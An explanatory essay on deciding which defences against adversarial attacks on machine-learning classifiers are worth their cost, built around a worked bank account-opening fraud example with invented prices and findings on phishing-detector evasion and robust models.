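Biggio and Roli advised designers to model the adversary, simulate the attack, and build a countermeasure if the damage is serious. Apruzzese and colleagues object that a damaging attack may not need a countermeasure if nobody would bother to launch it. They propose estimating how likely an attack is by comparing the attacker's benefit with the attacker's cost, then combining that likelihood with the damage to get the risk. The designer then weighs the risk against the cost of a countermeasure. If the risk is high and the cost is low, the designer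 should build the countermeasure, and in the opposite case should not. If both are high or both are low, the answer is "maybe".

Many hard decisions are "maybe", and settling them takes numbers. The procedure below adds these, along with the harm to honest users.

1. List the adversaries. Record what each gains from a success, and separately what the operator and its users lose.
2. List every route to that gain, including routes that avoid the classifier.
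3. Price each route per success, counting failed attempts, people's time and the risk of punishment.
4. Find the route that leaves the adversary the most profit. If all routes bring in the same amount, this is the cheapest one.
5. For each possible change, work out how much it lowers the profit on the adversary's best remaining route, and divide by the harm to honest users. Make the change with the highest ratio.
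6. Monitor which routes adversaries take, update the prices and repeat.

The adversary's gains and the defender's losses need separate entries because they often differ. Apruzzese and colleagues imagine a criminal who gets ransomware past a company's malware detector. If the company pays the ransom, the criminal gains what the company loses, but the detector's vendor may lose almost nothing. If the company refuses, the criminal gains nothing and the company still has to repair its systems.

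The time people spend building an attack is the easiest cost to overlook. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest estimating it from how long the attack's code took to write, though they call this imperfect. Whether the attack is profitable also depends on how long it keeps working. If the code costs $5,000 to write and each success earns $100, the attacker needs 50 successes to break even before the operator blocks the attack.

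### A worked example: opening a bank account remotely

Suppose a fraudster wants a bank account to receive stolen money, and a usable account is worth $1,000 to them. The prices and success rates in this example are invented. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* describes a real case in which fraudsters used stolen photos and deepfakes to pass a Chinese tax office's face check and obtained $77 million with false invoices.

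The fraudster has four routes:

- Face-swap video. The fraudster buys a stolen identity for $40 and injects false video, at $10 per try. Each try has a 10% chance of passing, and the bank allows five tries per identity.
- Forged document. The fraudster puts their own photo on a forged identity document, so the face check finds a real, matching face. A document costs $90 and passes 30% of the time, which makes $300 per account.
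- Recruited applicant. The fraudster pays a real person $400 to open an account and hand it over.
- Hijacked account. The fraudster takes over an existing customer's account by phishing, at an average cost of $600. This avoids the application checks altogether.

The cost of the face-swap route depends on how often the fraudster can reuse an identity. If tries are independent, the average cost per account is

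S / (1 − (1 − q)^n) + k / q

S is the price of an identity, n the number of tries allowed, q the chance of passing on each try and k the cost of a try. A fraudster allowed five tries passes at least once 41% of the time, so each account costs an average of $98 in identities and $100 in tries, or $198 in total.

The bank is considering four changes:

- A better liveness model would cut the chance of passing with a face-swap from 10% to 4% per try, but turn away 2,000 more of the bank's 100,000 honest applicants a year.
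- A dearer phone check would add $5 to the cost of each stolen identity or forged document, and turn away 500 more honest applicants.
- A three-day delay before customers can withdraw money from a new account would let the bank freeze half the stolen money, so a new account would be worth only $500 to the fraudster. It would turn nobody away, but all 100,000 honest customers would have to wait.
- A limit of two tries per identity would turn away 600 more honest applicants.

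Suppose an honest applicant who is turned away has to make a trip to a branch, which costs them $50, and the wait costs them $1. The table shows the fraudster's profit per account on each route.

| Change | Face-swap video | Forged document | Recruited applicant | Hijacked account | Yearly cost to honest applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | **$802** | $700 | $600 | $400 | |
| Better liveness model | $533 | **$700** | $600 | $400 | $100,000 |
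| Dearer phone check | **$790** | $683 | $600 | $400 | $25,000 |
| Delay before withdrawals | $302 | $200 | $100 | **$400** | $100,000 |
| Two tries per identity | $689 | **$700** | $600 | $400 | $30,000 |

The better liveness model more than doubles the cost of the face-swap route, but the fraudster's best profit falls by only $102 because they switch to forged documents. Limiting retries has the same effect for less than a third of the cost to honest applicants. The phone check hardly matters, since $5 is little compared with an account worth $1,000. (Against a spammer whose account earns a few cents, it would be decisive.)

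The delay lowers the adversary's best profit by $402, or about $4.00 for every $1,000 it costs honest applicants. The reduction per $1,000 is $3.40 for the retry limit, $1.00 for the liveness model and $0.50 for the phone check, so the bank should start with the delay.

The fraudster then hijacks existing accounts, and no further change to the application checks will lower the $400 profit. The bank might next delay large payments that existing customers make from unfamiliar devices. If this reduced the value of a hijacked account to $700, face-swap video would again be the most profitable method, at $302. The retry limit would now be useful because it would lower the fraudster's highest possible profit to $200. A fraudster who could make $250 per account at another bank would then go there, which protects this bank's customers but not the other bank's.

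### Making features expensive to fake

The easiest way to evade a classifier often involves changing only a few features. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, using 11,055 websites described by 30 features. They scored each change by the time it takes, with one unit for an edit a phisher can make within a day and four for something that takes weeks, such as building up a domain's age or traffic. They chose time because most phishing campaigns end within three days.

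Four kinds of phishing classifier had accuracies from 92.7% to 96.5%. For each, the median cost of disguising a detected phishing site was 2 units. Most of the cheapest disguises relied on the same three features, which included the site's security certificate and where its links led.

Allagan and colleagues explain why a better learning algorithm may not help. If at least half of the detected sites can evade detection with a single edit at the lowest price, the median cost of evasion can't exceed that price, whatever the algorithm. The designer has to remove the features that are cheap to fake or make them harder to fake.

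Removing only some of the easily changed features may achieve nothing. Allagan and colleagues tried a set of eight features that were mostly slow to change but still included the certificate, which a phisher can get free in a day. The median cost stayed at 2, and nearly all the lowest-cost disguises began with the certificate. When they also assumed that phishers had no time to make the slow features look fully legitimate, 17% to 19% of sites could no longer evade the three tree-based classifiers. But accuracy fell from 96.5% to 90.4% for the most accurate of the three.

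The dataset is old and leaves out many signals that modern detectors use, and the prices are estimates. The simulated phishers could only remove suspicious signs, not add reassuring ones, so real phishers might find cheaper disguises.

Dropping every feature an adversary can change sometimes lowers accuracy too much. It barely affected the Twitter bot detector described earlier, but Kireev and colleagues found that it reduced a home-loan model's accuracy from 68.0% to 55.6%, where guessing would score about 50%. A designer can instead look for versions of a feature that are harder to fake. Biggio and colleagues give the example of spam filters that match words approximately, so that a deliberate misspelling no longer hides a word.

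### Adding layers

A second check can multiply the difficulty of an attack. If a fake has a 10% chance of passing one check and a 30% chance of passing another, and the checks are independent, it passes both 3% of the time. Multiple checks are most useful when adversaries need a different trick for each and can't tell which check stopped them, as on Facebook.

Extra checks add little protection when one trick defeats several of them. In the account example, only the document check can stop a forged document that carries the fraudster's own photo.

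False alarms also add up. Two independent checks that each reject 2% of honest applicants together reject almost 4%. A designer can limit this by applying the second check only to cases where the first is inconclusive, but adversaries who clearly pass the first check will then never face the second.

### Giving slower or vaguer answers

Stein, Chen and Mangla, in *Facebook Immune System*, describe attack and defence as a cycle of four phases. In the first, the attack goes unnoticed. In the second, the defender notices it and prepares a response. In the third, the response makes the attack ineffective. In the fourth, the attacker realises this and begins to change the attack. *The Adversarial Cycle of Computer Attacks and Defenses* points out that the attacker controls the first two phases and the defender the last two. A defender therefore wants to detect attacks quickly and delay attackers'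 discovery of the response.

Suppose a fraudster has to test 20 versions of a fake video, one after another, to find one that works. This takes less than a day if the bank answers each application within an hour, but two months if the bank waits three days to answer. The fraudster could test all 20 versions at once, but would need 20 stolen identities, which would cost $800 at the price assumed earlier.

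A delay still works when the adversary knows about it, unlike a secret rule. But it makes honest applicants wait, and a vague refusal leaves them unable to correct mistakes. The bank could tell applicants immediately if a photo is blurred, and say less about signs of forgery. Vagueness does less harm where honest users rarely need an answer. For example, a social network can quietly stop counting suspicious "likes", and few honest users will notice.

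### Sending doubtful cases to people

Human review can make a strict classifier affordable. In the account example, the better liveness model turns away 2,000 more honest applicants, which costs $100,000. Suppose staff instead call each of them, at $10 per call, and accept 90%. The calls cost $20,000 and the remaining 200 refusals cost $10,000, for a total of $30,000.

That saving assumes the staff recognise the fraudsters among the doubtful cases. They must call suspected fraudsters too, so 10,000 fraudulent applications would add $100,000 to the cost of review. Review works best when each decision is valuable and adversaries have to pay for each attempt, as in lending. It works poorly for spam because another message costs the spammer almost nothing.

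### Retraining quickly on labels that adversaries can't change

An attack takes time to develop, and retraining the model can make the attack obsolete before it has paid for itself. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning* recommends quarterly retraining as a slow form of this defense. This may frustrate someone who has spent months copying a model, but most phishing campaigns finish long before the next update.

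In a talk about Facebook's defences, Stein (2011) also stressed speed. The right balance between prevention and response may depend on how much attacks cost. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) compares spending on finding weaknesses with spending on faster repair, in a mathematical model with arbitrary units. At the lowest attack cost tested, the best plan put all the extra money into faster repair. The defender's total cost was 4.10, compared with 6.57 under a plan that could improve only the search for weaknesses. When attacks cost twice as much, the best plan divided the money between the two. These results depend on the model's other assumptions, but they suggest that a defender can't prevent every cheap attack and should shorten those that succeed.

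Fast retraining also gives adversaries more chances to poison the data. *Attacks against machine learning, an overview* reports that attackers already do this, most commonly to shift the boundary between what a classifier treats as good and bad. They also abuse feedback mechanisms, such as the buttons people use to report spam.

To protect the labels, designers can attach a digital signature to each example and its label, so that any later change to either is detectable. They can also ask several people to label the same example, and keep old versions of the data so that the operator can return to one from before an attack. Signatures don't help if the label was wrong from the start, as when a group of fraudsters reports honest sellers. Biggio and colleagues therefore also recommend filtering out suspected attacks before training, or using learning methods that tolerate some bad data.

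Reliable labels are hard to get. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) says that a practical detector of abusive Facebook accounts needs enough of them, along with features that resist manipulation and the capacity to check potentially billions of accounts. A bank might retrain quickly on confirmed fraud but hold back unconfirmed reports until someone has checked a sample of them.

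### Do most applications need a robust model?

A robust model is hard for an adversary to fool, usually because its designers trained it on simulated attacks. Edward Raff, Michel Benaroch and Andrew Farris argue in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning* (AIES conference on AI ethics, 2025) that most applications have no immediate need for a robust model. Robust models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, and training one can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing.

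Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An error costs c_a on an attack and c_n on any other input. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model is wrong about attacks only as often as about anything else. Leaving out training costs, the two models are equally good when

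c_a × p × (A − z) = c_n × (1 − p) × z

The left side is what the robust model saves on attacks, and the right side is what it loses on other inputs. (The article's simplified formula for unequal costs appears to have dropped a z, but this version follows from its first equation.)

If both kinds of error cost the same, the equation reduces to z = p × A. With an ordinary accuracy of 95% and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using, which is demanding. The adversarially trained image classifier described earlier lost 13 percentage points of accuracy, which would be worthwhile only if at least about one input in seven were an attack.

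Raff and colleagues think operators can usually reduce the number of attacks more cheaply by other means, such as requiring a credit card to sign up, adding hand-written rules or retraining regularly. Operators can also audit a random sample of decisions to estimate p, the share of inputs that are attacks. If 30,000 audited decisions include no attacks, the operator can be 95% confident that p is less than 1 in 10,000.

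Raff and colleagues also review eight published attacks. In one, researchers printed a patch that, when worn on a hat, stops a face recogniser from identifying the wearer, but a conspicuous patch may attract a guard's attention. In another, attackers copied part of a company's spam filter, but its other defences still worked. For the Chinese tax fraud, Raff and colleagues recommend registering people in person and giving them a cryptographic key. They found robust models most useful when thieves have already stolen the data behind a model or when the model runs on customers' own machines.

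These arguments are weak for three kinds of system. The first is a system with no limit on queries. About one in six systems in the survey by Grosse and colleagues were of this kind. An adversary can keep testing such a system until something works, and a sign-up charge hardly matters when one account allows endless attempts.

The second is a system where each successful attack is very valuable. If attacks are 1 input in 10,000 but an error on an attack costs 100 times as much as any other error, the robust model can lose 0.94 percentage points of accuracy, compared with less than 0.01 if all errors cost the same.

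The third is a system that its operator can't update quickly. Antivirus software partly fits this description, because anyone can buy a copy and study it for as long as they like. Attackers worked out which text strings one product, Cylance, treated as signs of safe software, and added them to malicious files. Raff and colleagues accept that robust methods were among the few workable defenses.

The break-even formula also treats p as fixed, although adversaries attack more often once they discover that a method works. Microsoft's detections of invisible characters in phishing emails rose about sixtyfold in a day. If attacks rose from 1 to 60 in every 10,000 inputs, the acceptable loss of accuracy at equal costs would rise from about 0.01 to 0.57 percentage points. A designer relying on an audit from the week before would have made the wrong choice, and training a robust model after the rise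 would take time.

The two sides disagree less than the article's title suggests. Raff and colleagues recommend robust models for the riskiest systems run by banks, governments, and companies whose models are built into other firms' products. Their claim about most other applications is plausible, but they rated the likelihood and cost of different attacks using judgement rather than measured attack rates.

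Even a bank needs to check whether fooling the model is the adversary's cheapest route. In the account example, the better liveness model raised the cost of a face-swap account from $198 to $467, but the increase above $300 was wasted because the adversary could use a forged document for $300 instead. Making a model more robust is worth paying for only until fooling it costs as much as the next cheapest route, unless the designer can make that route more expensive too.

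### Choosing when the prices are uncertain

A designer rarely knows these prices accurately, and underestimating the adversary can be expensive. Kireev and colleagues found that a model trained against an attacker with a budget of 10 still let an attacker with a budget of 1,000 make high profits.

Designers don't need to estimate every cost with the same care. When Allagan and colleagues doubled the assumed cost of the easiest edits, the median cost of a disguise also doubled. Doubling the assumed cost of the slow changes did not affect the median, because phishers had no reason to make those changes. Designers should therefore spend most of their research on the cheapest methods and the ones adversaries are likely to use instead.

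Designers can then vary each uncertain figure and report where the preferred design changes. For Biggio and colleagues' intrusion detector, the preferred design changed when attackers had planted about 1% of the training data. In the account example, the bank first chose the delay before withdrawals. The table shows when the retry limit would become the better first change, if the other figures stay the same.

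| Uncertain figure | Assumed value | Retry limit is better |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a hijacked account | $600 | Below about $540 |
| Cost of the wait to each honest customer | $1 | Above about $1.18 |
| Share of stolen money that the delay saves | 50% | Below about 34% |

The first two switching points are close to the assumed values, so the bank shouldn't rely on this ranking until it has better figures. It could ask customers how much the wait would matter to them and try the delay on a random sample of new accounts.

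If a stolen identity cost $5 instead of $40, the delay would clearly be better than the retry limit. The limit would lower the fraudster's best profit by only about $14, because a fraudster who ran out of tries could cheaply buy another identity.

The bank should also test fraudsters with different payoffs:

- If an account is worth $250 to the fraudster, the retry limit alone makes every route unprofitable, so the delay is unnecessary.
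- If it is worth $500, the delay leaves a profit of about $52 on face-swap video. Adding the retry limit turns this into a loss.
- If it is worth $1,000, adding the retry limit to the delay achieves nothing, because the fraudster hijacks an existing account instead.
- If it is worth $5,000, hijacking still earns $4,400 after all four changes, so the bank has to protect existing accounts first.

A bank that considered only the $1,000 fraudster would reject a combination that stops the $500 one. Which type of fraudster matters more depends on how many there are of each and how much their victims lose. The bank can estimate both from confirmed frauds, though it will miss those it never discovered. It should also keep checking the figures that are close to a switching point. If the price of a hijacked account fell from $600 to $500, the bank would need to reconsider the delay even if its own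 fraud figures hadn't yet changed.
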